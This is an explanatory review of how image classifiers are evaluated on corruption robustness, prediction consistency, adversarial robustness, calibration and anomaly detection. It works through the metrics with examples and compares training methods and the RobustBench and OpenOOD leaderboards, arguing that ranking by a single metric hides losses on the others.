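# Comparing training methods on several safety measures at once: robustness, anomaly detection and uncertainty

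## Five properties measured on one trained network

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "lighthouse" or "strawberry". Researchers usually judge it by accuracy, the share of new test pictures, collected in the same way as the training pictures, that it labels correctly. Five other properties also matter once the classifier is in use. Corruption robustness is how well it handles fog, blur or camera noise, which can ruin the answers of a network that does well on clean photographs. Prediction consistency is how reliably it keeps the same answer when the picture barely changes. Adversarial robustness is how well it resists an attacker who tries to cause errors by changing pixel values too slightly for the eye to notice. Calibration is how closely the probabilities it attaches to its answers match how often those answers are right,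 since the probabilities can be much too high. Anomaly detection is how well it detects pictures that belong under none of the labels, which otherwise get a label anyway. *PIXMIX* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021) calls these properties safety measures and reports all five for a range of training methods.

A training method is a way of producing a network. It may distort the training pictures in a particular way, use a particular loss (the quantity that training drives down), or train the network on other data first. To compare methods, an experimenter trains the same kind of network once with each method and once in the standard way, then measures each method's results against the standard network, called the baseline. Methods tend to improve some properties and worsen others. For example, a method can make a network more reliable on foggy pictures but worse at flagging pictures of things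 that were absent from its training.

Most of the published numbers come from three collections of photographs. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain colour pictures, 32 pixels on a side, in 10 and 100 classes. Each has 50,000 pictures for training and 10,000 for testing. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training pictures in 1,000 classes, and researchers use its 50,000 validation pictures as a test set.

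### One representation and one read-out

A neural network classifier has two parts. A long stack of layers turns the pixels of a picture $x$ into a list of a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, $h(x)$, the representation. One last layer, the read-out, then computes a score for each class, $z_k = w_k \cdot h(x) + b_k$, with weights $w_k$ and an offset $b_k$ that training has fixed. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into class probabilities:

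$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

The network predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence. With three classes and logits of 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities are roughly 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

Accuracy and all five safety measures depend on this one pipeline. The network is accurate if $h$ places pictures of a class on the right side of the read-out's boundaries. It is robust if $h(x)$ does not cross a boundary when fog, a slight tilt or an attacker changes $x$. An anomaly detector works only if $h$ places foreign pictures where ordinary pictures rarely land, or at least where the read-out gives no class a high probability. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) points out that deep anomaly detectors typically borrow a representation that a network learned for another task, such as classification.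 So a method that reshapes $h$ to resist fog also changes the representation that the detector uses.

Calibration is a partial exception, because a simple adjustment to the logits can change it after training. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) recommends temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a single number $T$ that the experimenter fits on held-out pictures. With $T = 2$, the logits above become 2, 1 and 0.5. The confidence falls from 0.84 to 0.63, but the prediction stays the same, so accuracy does not change. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports results with and without temperature scaling, because differences in models' general level of confidence can hide other differences in their calibration.

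### Corruptions and flickering predictions

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard tests for corruption robustness and prediction consistency. Its ImageNet-C benchmark applies 15 kinds of corruption (noise, blur, weather, and digital artefacts such as JPEG compression) to the ImageNet validation images, each at five severities, which gives 75 altered copies of the validation set. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C do the same for the smaller CIFAR images. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions because earlier work had found that networks tuned to one distortion often fail on others.

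Let $E_{s,c}$ be the share of pictures that a network misclassifies under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error, and its mean over the 15 corruptions, are

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}, \qquad \mathrm{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} \mathrm{CE}_c$$

AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, serves here only as a baseline. Fog hides an object more than a change of brightness does, and dividing by AlexNet's errors makes results on the two more comparable. A lower mCE is better. A ResNet-50, a common mid-sized network, misclassifies 23.9% of clean ImageNet pictures and has an mCE of 76.7, which is a percentage of AlexNet's errors, not of corrupted pictures. An mCE can also exceed 100. SqueezeNet, a very small network, has an mCE of 104.4, even though it makes slightly fewer errors than AlexNet on clean pictures (41.8% against 43.5%).

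According to *AUGMIX* (Hendrycks, Cubuk and colleagues, 2019), the CIFAR versions omit the division, so their mCE is just the average error rate. A CIFAR-100 baseline with an mCE of 50.0 gets half the corrupted pictures wrong.

A network can score well on mCE because it is accurate on clean pictures. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also define a relative mCE, which subtracts the clean error from each $E_{s,c}$, for both the network and AlexNet, before taking the ratio. It measures how much the network's error rises when the picture degrades, relative to AlexNet's. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the mCE fell by more than 23 points, but the relative mCE did not improve. Most later comparisons report the plain mCE.

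Prediction consistency needs sequences of pictures. ImageNet-P applies 10 kinds of gentle change and builds from each validation picture a sequence of more than 30 frames, in which, say, the scene slides sideways one pixel at a time. The flip probability for a kind of change $p$, over $m$ sequences of $n$ frames, is

$$\mathrm{FP}_p = \frac{F_1 + F_2 + \dots + F_m}{m\,(n-1)}$$

where $F_i$ counts the flips in sequence $i$, that is, the frames whose predicted class differs from that of the frame just before. Each sequence has $n-1$ such steps. If the predictions over five frames run cat, cat, dog, cat, cat, then two of the four steps are flips and the value is 0.5. Noise sequences have no natural order, so there the formula compares every frame with the clean first one, and the same five predictions would give one mismatch in four. Dividing by AlexNet's flip probability gives the flip rate,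 and the mean over the 10 kinds of change is the mean flip rate, mFR. On CIFAR the division again drops out. Lower is better.

An mFR means little without the error rate, because its formula does not use the true label. A network that is consistently wrong scores as well as one that is consistently right, and a network that answers "cat" to every picture has a perfect mFR of zero.

### An attacker with a budget

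The corruptions in ImageNet-C are the same for every network, whereas in an adversarial test the tester alters the pictures separately for each network, choosing changes that cause it to make errors. The tester first sets a budget, which limits the size of the changes. Usually this is an $\ell_\infty$ budget $\varepsilon$, which allows every colour value in the picture to change by up to $\varepsilon$. If colour values run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255, a budget of 2/255 allows each value to move up to two steps in either direction.

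Within the budget, the attacker looks for the change that makes the loss as large as possible. The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

At each step, the attacker computes how the loss $L$ of the network with weights $\theta$ changes with each colour value, then moves every value a small distance $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then clips the result back into the allowed set $x+\mathcal{S}$ around the original picture $x$. After a set number of steps, the tester checks whether the network still gives the right label $y$. The metric is the error rate on the attacked pictures, and lower is better.

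In the PixMix comparison, Hendrycks and colleagues used an attack budget of 2/255 and 20 steps. Their CIFAR-100 baseline misclassified 96.8% of the attacked images even with this small budget. On ImageNet, every network they tested fell to zero accuracy, and they left out the attack column.

An error rate under PGD is a lower bound on the damage an attacker could do, since a better search might find errors that PGD missed. Mądry and colleagues give some evidence that the bound is fairly tight for attacks that rely on gradients. When they restarted the search from 100,000 random points around individual pictures, the final losses clustered closely, with no extreme outliers. They concede that the search could have missed isolated points with much higher loss.

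Corruption robustness measures average performance over input changes chosen independently of the network, while adversarial robustness measures performance under the worst change in a small set, so a network could do well on one and badly on the other.

### When 80% confidence should mean 80% right

If a network is calibrated, about 80 of 100 predictions it makes with confidence 0.8 should be correct. Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as $\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p$ for every $p$, where $\hat{Y}$ is the prediction, $Y$ the true label and $\hat{P}$ the confidence.

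A finite test set rarely holds many predictions at exactly 0.8, so in practice the tester sorts predictions by confidence, groups them into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the absolute gaps, and the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error squares them first:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\left|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\right|$$

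$$\mathrm{RMS} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\left(\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\right)^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of pictures and $|B_m|$ the number in bin $m$. Lower is better for both. Take 100 pictures and three bins, with invented numbers:

| Bin | Pictures | Average confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 0.95 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.05 too confident |
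| Middle | 30 | 0.75 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.15 too confident |
| Low | 20 | 0.50 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.05 too cautious |

The ECE is $0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.15 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.08$, or 8%. The RMS error is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.0025 + 0.3 \times 0.0225 + 0.2 \times 0.0025} = \sqrt{0.0085} \approx 0.092$, or 9.2%. With the same bins, the RMS error is never smaller than the ECE, and it gives large gaps extra weight. The middle bin, which has the largest gap (0.15), accounts for 56% of the ECE and 79% of the sum under the square root.

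The choice of bins can change the measured error. If the tester had put all 100 pictures in a single bin, the average confidence would be 0.80 and the accuracy 0.74, for an ECE of 6%, because underconfidence in the low bin would cancel some of the overconfidence elsewhere. ECE calculations commonly use 15 bins of equal width. For the RMS error, the AugMix paper by Hendrycks and colleagues used adaptive bins of 100 predictions each, so that every bin has enough pictures for a usable estimate.

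A well-calibrated network can still be a poor classifier. A network that guesses at random among ten classes and always reports a confidence of about 0.1 is nearly perfectly calibrated, even though its predictions are useless. Calibration error also depends heavily on which pictures are used to measure it. In the PixMix comparison, the CIFAR-100 baseline has an RMS calibration error of 14.6% on clean pictures and 31.2% on corrupted ones, and the summary tables give the figure for corrupted pictures.

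### Ranking foreign pictures above ordinary ones

A detector computes an anomaly score from a trained network's outputs or features, with high scores for images that seem unlike the training data. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed the simplest detector, which uses the maximum softmax probability as the network's confidence. The anomaly score is the negative of this confidence, so lower confidence gives a higher score.

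The usual metric is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of anomalies caught against the share of ordinary pictures wrongly flagged, for every possible threshold on the anomaly score. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous picture gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 100% is perfect and 50% is no better than chance.

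For example, suppose the network's confidence is 0.99, 0.90 and 0.60 on three ordinary pictures, and 0.95, 0.55 and 0.40 on three anomalous ones. There are nine pairs of one ordinary and one anomalous picture, and a pair is ranked correctly if the ordinary picture has the higher confidence. The anomaly at 0.95 ranks correctly against only one ordinary picture, the one at 0.99. The anomalies at 0.55 and 0.40 fall below all three ordinary pictures, which adds six correct pairs. Seven of the nine pairs are therefore correct, so the AUROC is 78%.

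The AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so a detector can work even when the values are absurd. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%. The AUROC was still 90%, because real digits usually received even higher confidence.

AUROC doesn't depend on how rare anomalies are, but the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) does. Precision is the share of flagged pictures that are anomalous, and recall is the share of anomalies that are flagged. One common way to compute the area is to rank the pictures from highest to lowest anomaly score and average the precision at each anomaly. In the example, the first two pictures on the list are anomalies (precision 1 and 1) and the last anomaly comes fifth (precision 3/5), so the AUPR is about 87%. If there were five copies of each ordinary picture, the AUROC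 would stay at 78%, but the last anomaly would come thirteenth, with a precision of 3/13, and the AUPR would drop to 74%. Higher is better for AUPR too, but its chance level is the share of anomalies in the test. That share is one in six in the Outlier Exposure paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, which tests with one anomaly for every five ordinary pictures.

Some papers instead report the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate (FPR95), for which lower is better, but they define it in two ways. Hendrycks and colleagues count anomalies as the positives, so their FPR95 is the share of ordinary pictures that raise a false alarm when the threshold catches 95% of anomalies. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) counts ordinary pictures as the positives, so its FPR95 is the share of anomalies mistaken for ordinary when the threshold accepts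 95% of ordinary pictures. In the six-picture example, where 95% has to mean all three positives, the same network and detector score 67% under the first definition (two false alarms out of three) and 33% under the second (one missed anomaly out of three). AUROC does not depend on which group counts as positive, which is one good reason for its popularity.

The baseline values from the PixMix comparison give a feel for the scales:

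| Measure | Metric | Better | CIFAR-100 baseline | ImageNet baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption robustness | mCE | lower | 50.0 | 78.2 |
| Prediction consistency | mFR | lower | 10.7 | 58.0 |
| Adversarial robustness | PGD error, budget 2/255 | lower | 96.8 | left out |
| Calibration | RMS error on corrupted pictures | lower | 31.2 | 12.0 |
| Anomaly detection | AUROC | higher | 77.7 | 79.7 |

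All the entries are percentages, but they measure different things. The mFR of 10.7 on CIFAR-100 is the actual flip rate, while the 58.0 on ImageNet is a percentage of AlexNet's flip rate. A point of AUROC and a point of mCE also have no common unit.

### Changed inputs and foreign classes

The phrase "out-of-distribution" covers two situations that call for opposite responses. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) calls them covariate shift and semantic shift. Under covariate shift, the pictures look different but the classes stay the same, and the network should still label them correctly. Under semantic shift, the picture shows something outside the list of classes, so no label is right and the system should flag the picture or refuse to answer.

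A cartoon of a lighthouse is a case of covariate shift. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced the usual test for such cases, ImageNet-R, which holds 30,000 paintings, toys, origami, tattoos, embroideries and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. The annotators who built the original ImageNet were told to collect only photographs, so renditions were largely missing from training. Hendrycks and colleagues gathered them mainly from Flickr, had paid annotators filter them, and then had graduate students check the labels. A ResNet-50 misclassifies 7.9% of ordinary photographs of these 200 classes and 63.9% of the renditions. A person would recognize the class in most renditions, so the test counts a wrong label as an error and gives no credit for flagging the image as an anomaly.

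A photograph of a house number is a case of semantic shift for a CIFAR-10 network, because it belongs to none of the network's ten classes of animals and vehicles. In the PixMix comparison, the anomalies come from seven sources, including house numbers, textures, indoor and outdoor scenes, and several kinds of synthetic pattern. One of these patterns is pure Gaussian noise. Gaussian noise is also one of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C, where it is added to ordinary images. The network should still recognize a bird under added noise, but the detector should flag an image that contains only noise.

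When an attacker alters a photograph of a bird, the correct label is still "bird", so Yang and colleagues count adversarial examples as covariate shift. Unlike a cartoon or a foggy image, an adversarial example looks unaltered to a person and is designed to fool one specific network.

The boundary between a change of appearance and a change of class is not always clear. CIFAR-10 has classes for automobiles and trucks, CIFAR-100 has one for pickup trucks, and it is debatable how foreign a pickup truck is to a CIFAR-10 network. The right response also depends on how the system is used. Yang and colleagues mention that in medical imaging, one may want the system to decline any input that deviates from its training data, even if it belongs to a familiar class. Accuracy on oddly lit scans would then be irrelevant. The published comparisons all assume the more common goal of classifying familiar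 objects despite changes in appearance and flagging objects from new classes.

### The methods that keep coming up

Most of the methods in these comparisons are augmentations, which alter the pictures during training and leave the rest of the process mostly unchanged. Cutout blanks out a random square of each picture so the network cannot rely on one part of the object. Mixup takes a weighted average of two pictures, pixel by pixel, and averages their labels with the same weights, so a blend of 70% cat and 30% dog has the target "0.7 cat, 0.3 dog". CutMix pastes a rectangle from one picture into another and weights the two labels by the area each picture fills.

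AutoAugment automatically searches combinations of simple operations, such as rotations and colour shifts, and keeps those that give the best accuracy on held-out pictures. Some of these operations resemble the ImageNet-C corruptions, so the AugMix experiments left them out to keep the test fair.

AugMix applies several short random chains of such operations to the same picture, blends the results with random weights, then blends that mixture with the original. The full method also adds a term to the loss that penalises the network for giving different probabilities to the original and two augmented versions. On CIFAR-10-C, Hendrycks and colleagues measured an error of 26.9% for standard training, 13.1% for the blending alone and 11.2% with the extra term. The PixMix comparison trains AugMix without this term to save memory.

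Stylised training, called SIN for Stylized ImageNet, uses a second neural network to repaint training photographs in the style of artworks. The main network then trains on both the repainted pictures and the originals. Repainting scrambles texture but mostly keeps shape, which is meant to make the main network rely less on texture.

Label smoothing changes the training targets and leaves the images unchanged. The standard target is probability 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Label smoothing takes a small amount, say 0.1, from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all classes. With ten classes, the target becomes 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others, so the loss no longer rewards confidence close to 1.

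Adversarial training runs the attack inside the training loop. For each batch of pictures the trainer searches for the most damaging change within the budget, then updates the network on the damaged pictures. In the notation of Mądry and colleagues the goal is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner search makes training roughly ten times slower, and the resulting networks usually make noticeably more errors on clean pictures.

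Outlier Exposure targets anomaly detection directly. The trainer collects a large, varied set of pictures from outside the training classes and adds a second term to the loss, which pushes the network towards equal probabilities for all classes on those pictures:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[H(\mathcal{U};\, p(x'))\right]$$

Here $x'$ is an outlier, $\mathcal{U}$ is the uniform distribution over classes, $H$ is the cross-entropy (smallest when $p(x')$ is uniform), and $\lambda$ is the weight of the second term, 0.5 in the image experiments. The training and test outliers come from different datasets. With CIFAR-10 as the training set and maximum softmax probability as the detector, Hendrycks and colleagues raised the average AUROC from 89.3% to 97.8% and cut the false-alarm rate at 95% detection from 34.9% to 9.5%, averaged over ten runs.

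## What a ranking by one metric leaves out

Researchers use results like the AUROC gain from Outlier Exposure to rank methods by one column of a table and treat the top one as the best, but which method comes first depends heavily on the column. In the PixMix comparison, Hendrycks and colleagues report twelve columns of results for fourteen ImageNet training methods, including the baseline, and six methods come first in at least one column.

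### Six winners among fourteen methods

The fourteen include the six augmentations described above and PixMix, which mixes training pictures with fractals and other intricate images. Six others train on noise or attacks. Speckle adds speckle noise to the training pictures, and ANT adds noise that an adversary has shaped to cause errors. EDSR and Noise2Net distort each picture by passing it through an image-to-image network with noisy weights. The last two use adversarial training, one with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and the other with an $\ell_2$ budget, which limits the total size of the change across the picture. Hendrycks and colleagues list these six separately because noise in training can resemble the noise in the tests and give a method an unfair advantage.

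The table shows the baseline and the six winners, with each method's place among the fourteen in brackets. Higher is better for AUROC, and lower is better for the other metrics.

| Method | Clean error | mCE | Error on renditions | mFR | RMS calibration error, corrupted | RMS calibration error, renditions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 23.9 (9=) | 78.2 (12) | 63.8 (11) | 58.0 (13) | 12.0 (14) | 19.7 (10) | 79.7 (8=) |
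| AutoAugment | 22.4 (1) | 73.8 (9) | 61.9 (7) | 54.2 (9) | 8.0 (4) | 12.6 (4) | 84.4 (4) |
| EDSR | 23.5 (8) | 65.4 (1) | 60.3 (4) | 44.6 (3) | 8.4 (5) | 16.7 (9) | 71.7 (13) |
| Noise2Net | 22.7 (4=) | 71.6 (6) | 57.6 (1) | 51.5 (7) | 8.9 (6) | 15.2 (7) | 84.8 (2=) |
| $\ell_2$ adversarial | 37.2 (13) | 85.5 (13) | 63.0 (10) | 29.2 (1) | 9.7 (9) | 10.7 (2) | 78.9 (10) |
| $\ell_\infty$ adversarial | 45.5 (14) | 92.6 (14) | 65.2 (13) | 38.5 (2) | 10.2 (10) | 10.2 (1) | 69.8 (14) |
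| PixMix | 22.6 (2=) | 65.8 (2) | 60.1 (3) | 51.1 (5) | 6.3 (1) | 11.0 (3) | 85.7 (1) |

EDSR has the lowest corruption error (mCE) but comes thirteenth on anomaly detection. Its AUROC of 71.7 means that the detector ranks about 28 in 100 pairs of normal and anomalous inputs in the wrong order, compared with 20 for the baseline. PixMix's mCE is only 0.4 points worse than EDSR's, and its AUROC is 14 points better. Someone who compared the methods on mCE alone would pick EDSR and miss this difference in anomaly detection.

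The network from $\ell_2$ adversarial training ranks first by flip rate, with an mFR of 29.2, half the baseline's. Flip rate doesn't measure accuracy, though, so consistently wrong predictions still score well. This network misclassifies 37.2% of clean pictures, against 23.9% for the baseline, and its corruption error is also worse.

The oddest case is calibration on renditions, where the network trained with $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training has the lowest calibration error, 10.2, despite misclassifying 65.2% of the images. Its calibration error is low because its confidence on renditions roughly matches its poor accuracy there. On clean photographs, it has the highest classification error and the highest calibration error (15.5) of the fourteen networks.

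AutoAugment has the lowest clean error, Noise2Net has the lowest error on renditions, and both beat the baseline in every column of the table. But readers can't tell from a single column whether its winner also beats the baseline on the other measures, as Noise2Net does, or does worse on some of them, as EDSR does.

### RobustBench

Two public leaderboards have standardised how methods are ranked on a single safety measure. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set one up for adversarial robustness, with separate boards for different data sets and kinds of change to the input. The main CIFAR-10 board uses an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, four times the budget in the PixMix comparison.

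The board ranks networks by robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a network classifies correctly under attack. The standard attack is AutoAttack, a sequence of four attacks, each of which runs only on the pictures that the earlier ones failed to break. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step sizes. The third searches for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses only the network's outputs, without gradients. If anyone finds an attack that reduces a network's accuracy further, the board also shows that lower accuracy.

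The leaderboard's other columns give accuracy on clean images, the network's architecture, the publication venue and whether training used extra data, but none of these affects the rank. In late 2020, for example, the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard in RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* had 46 entries. The top network had 91.10% clean accuracy and 65.87% robust accuracy. A network with standard training had the highest clean accuracy, 94.78%, but ranked last because its robust accuracy was zero.

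The leaderboard has no column for calibration, anomaly detection or prediction consistency. Croce and colleagues measured calibration and anomaly detection on the networks they had collected. The $\ell_\infty$-robust CIFAR-10 networks had an average expected calibration error of 21%, compared with 4% for the standard network, and one reached 70%. Most of the robust networks were underconfident. Temperature scaling removed much but not all of the gap in calibration error between the robust networks and the standard one.

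The anomaly detection test used maximum softmax probability, with images from CIFAR-100, house numbers and textures as the anomalies. Various $\ell_\infty$ training methods gave a lower AUROC than standard training. Networks trained against $\ell_2$ attacks generally detected anomalies about as well as standard ones, and one method that explicitly trained for both robustness and anomaly detection did better. Robust networks also tended to be more accurate on CIFAR-10-C, which the ranking leaves out too. A highly ranked method can therefore be worse than standard training on one unranked measure and better on another.

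RobustBench ranks corruption robustness on separate boards. The ImageNet board later gained a second test, 3D Common Corruptions, but RobustBench kept sorting the entries by ImageNet-C. A small correction to how the evaluation prepared the ImageNet-C images swapped the top two entries. In November 2025, RobustBench still described its scope as $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and common-corruption robustness. As of May 2026, the latest announcement on its package page was from May 2022, though maintainers can add networks without announcing them.

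*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) also disputes whether the ranked column is a good measure of robustness. It argues that the 8/255 limit on changes to each pixel is unrealistically large, because even simple detectors catch nearly all of the altered pictures.

### OpenOOD

The other leaderboard, OpenOOD, compares methods for anomaly detection. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) focuses on two AUROC averages and lists clean accuracy beside them. One average covers "near" anomalies, which resemble the training classes. For a CIFAR-10 network, these are pictures from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The other covers "far" anomalies, such as handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.

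A method can improve one average and worsen the other. On a 200-class version of ImageNet, Outlier Exposure raised the near AUROC from 83.3 to 84.8 but lowered the far AUROC from 90.1 to 89.0, compared with standard training and maximum softmax probability. The ranking also changes with the data set. A detector called ASH, which prunes and simplifies the network's internal activations before computing the score, reached a far AUROC of 95.7 on full ImageNet, compared with 85.2 for maximum softmax probability. On CIFAR-10, ASH reached only 78.5, while maximum softmax probability reached 90.7. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no method is best in every case.

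Twenty of the entries in the main comparison are detectors that work on an already trained network. They don't change its predictions, so all twenty have the same clean accuracy on each data set, and choosing among them by AUROC can't make the classifier worse at recognizing foggy pictures. Entries that change the training can make the classifier worse. G-ODIN, which trains a modified read-out, raised the far AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 77.8 to 85.7, but accuracy fell from 77.3% to 74.5%. The published tables show that loss because they report accuracy, but they don't report calibration, adversarial robustness or prediction consistency, so a loss in any of those would go unnoticed.

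OpenOOD also includes robustness in the metric it ranks by. Its "full-spectrum" leaderboards add corrupted images, renditions and a newly collected set of ordinary photographs to the in-distribution test data, so a detector that flags a blurry photo of a dog as out-of-distribution gets a lower AUROC. Zhang and colleagues found this setting much harder for all current methods.

In January 2026, the site for OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) had six leaderboards and 40 methods, and its only news item was its launch in June 2023. Papers still run similar comparisons themselves. *RankOOD* (2026), for example, compares its method with 35 others on near and far anomalies, using average AUROC and FPR95. The main text includes only the methods that ranked in the top five in at least one setting, and the rest are in the supplement, so a method with a middling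 AUROC but strengths on other measures would appear only there.

### How an unmeasured loss spreads

Selecting training methods by one metric can make other safety properties worse, even if nobody intends that. Suppose many groups each try a change to training and publish it if the ranked metric improves. Some changes improve that metric but worsen another property, and they get published as easily as changes with no side effects.

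A simple model shows when this matters. Let $g$ be a method's result on the ranked metric and $h$ its result on an unreported one, both signed so that higher is better and measured in standard deviations from the average method. If $g$ and $h$ follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, the winner among $n$ independent methods has an expected unreported result of

$$\mathbb{E}[h_{\text{winner}}] = \rho\,\mathbb{E}[\max(g_1,\dots,g_n)]$$

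With 14 methods, the expected maximum is about 1.70. If the correlation is $\rho = -0.5$, the winner is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the typical method on the unreported metric. Comparing more methods makes this worse. With 40, the expected maximum rises to 2.16 and the shortfall to 1.08. If the correlation is positive, the winner tends to be better than average on the unreported metric too. If it is zero, the winner is average in expectation, but in any one comparison it is as likely to be below average as above.

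Later work builds on the top-ranked method. Croce and colleagues observe that the best entries on their $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ leaderboards were still variants of PGD adversarial training, with additions such as extra data, early stopping and averaged weights. If PGD adversarial training harms calibration or anomaly detection, each variant starts with the same problem, and the ranking gives designers no reason to fix it.

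Many researchers download pretrained networks from Torchvision, a software library whose maintainers have released newer versions of the networks with higher accuracy. Xiong, Xu and Yao (2025), in *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, found that the newer versions are markedly worse at anomaly detection. They traced the drop to augmentations in the new training recipes by comparing the largest logits on familiar and unfamiliar pictures. Anyone who switches to the newer weights for their accuracy also gets weaker anomaly detection, even if they have never trained a network.

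This case also shows that such a loss need not be permanent. Xiong and colleagues propose one repair for a trained network and another that changes the training, and they report better detection with strong accuracy. They could find the loss only by measuring anomaly detection.

The same gap appears in test-time adaptation, where a network keeps adjusting to the pictures it receives in use. In the "open-set" version, some of those pictures are foreign and should be rejected. *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy* (Li and Shelhamer, 2026) reports accuracy and anomaly detection together and finds that current methods have difficulty balancing the two. The methods also fail to filter out some foreign pictures, which then influence the network's updates.

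### What a rank is worth to a user

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, describe the mismatch in economic terms. They discuss leaderboards for language-processing systems, but most of their argument also applies to images. In economics, utility is the benefit a consumer gets from a good. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky treat a leaderboard as a consumer whose utility depends only on a model's rank, and compare it with people who use models and care about several properties. If a user's utility differs from the leaderboard's, the top-ranked model may be a poor choice for that user.

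A model's rank improves only when it overtakes another model, but users can benefit from smaller gains in accuracy too. A typical ranking also ignores practical concerns such as the model's size, speed and energy use. It doesn't reflect robustness to attacks or unfamiliar data unless the test measures it.

In one example, a simple word-counting system has 78% accuracy, a small neural network 81% and a very large one 92%. A lightweight model with 85% accuracy could be what many users want, but it would not rank first, so the leaderboard gives researchers little reason to build it.

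No single ranking can suit every user, so Ethayarajh and Jurafsky want leaderboards to require figures for the properties users care about. Each user could then filter the models and re-rank them by a combined score with their own weights. They think voluntary reporting is not enough because people have little incentive to do it.

Suppose a user filters the fourteen ImageNet methods, looking for steady predictions but rejecting any method with a clean error above 24% or an AUROC below the baseline's 79.7. The clean-error limit removes both adversarially trained networks, and the AUROC limit removes EDSR. Of the remaining methods, ANT has the lowest mFR, at 48.0, with a clean error of 23.9 and an AUROC of 80.9. It ranked fourth before filtering. Filters cover only the properties they are set on, so a user who set no limit on calibration would not notice that ANT's calibration error on clean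 pictures is 7.0, compared with 5.6 for the baseline.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge limits to their critique. Researchers built smaller and faster language models even though the rankings gave them no credit for it, because such models are useful in themselves. DistilBERT, for example, was 40% smaller than the model it was trained to imitate and kept 97% of its measured language ability. Leaderboards also do not necessarily push people towards fragile models, although they give no extra credit for avoiding fragility.

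### The case for one number

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also credit leaderboards with driving much of the progress in language processing, and there are good reasons to keep single metrics in image classification too. The first is comparability. If each paper chooses its own attack, a high robust accuracy may only mean that the attack was weak, so rankings mean little until someone runs the same strong test on every method. Croce and colleagues describe a defence whose designers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack reduced it to 18.5%, and Square Attack run from 30 random starts reduced it to 7.4%.

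Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) report that comparisons between papers on attacks are still unreliable. They attribute this partly to uneven computing budgets and to library versions of attacks that programmers rewrote without checking them against the original code.

A shared metric also lets organisers write rules that are hard to agree on for many metrics at once. RobustBench excludes networks with random elements, networks whose gradients are zero and networks that solve an optimisation problem for each image, because these features can defeat standard attacks without adding much real robustness. OpenOOD uses separate anomalies for tuning and testing, and any outliers used in training must come from different classes than the test anomalies. Zhang and colleagues admit that OpenOOD's first version lacked the second rule, so part of the test silently became ordinary classification of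 known classes.

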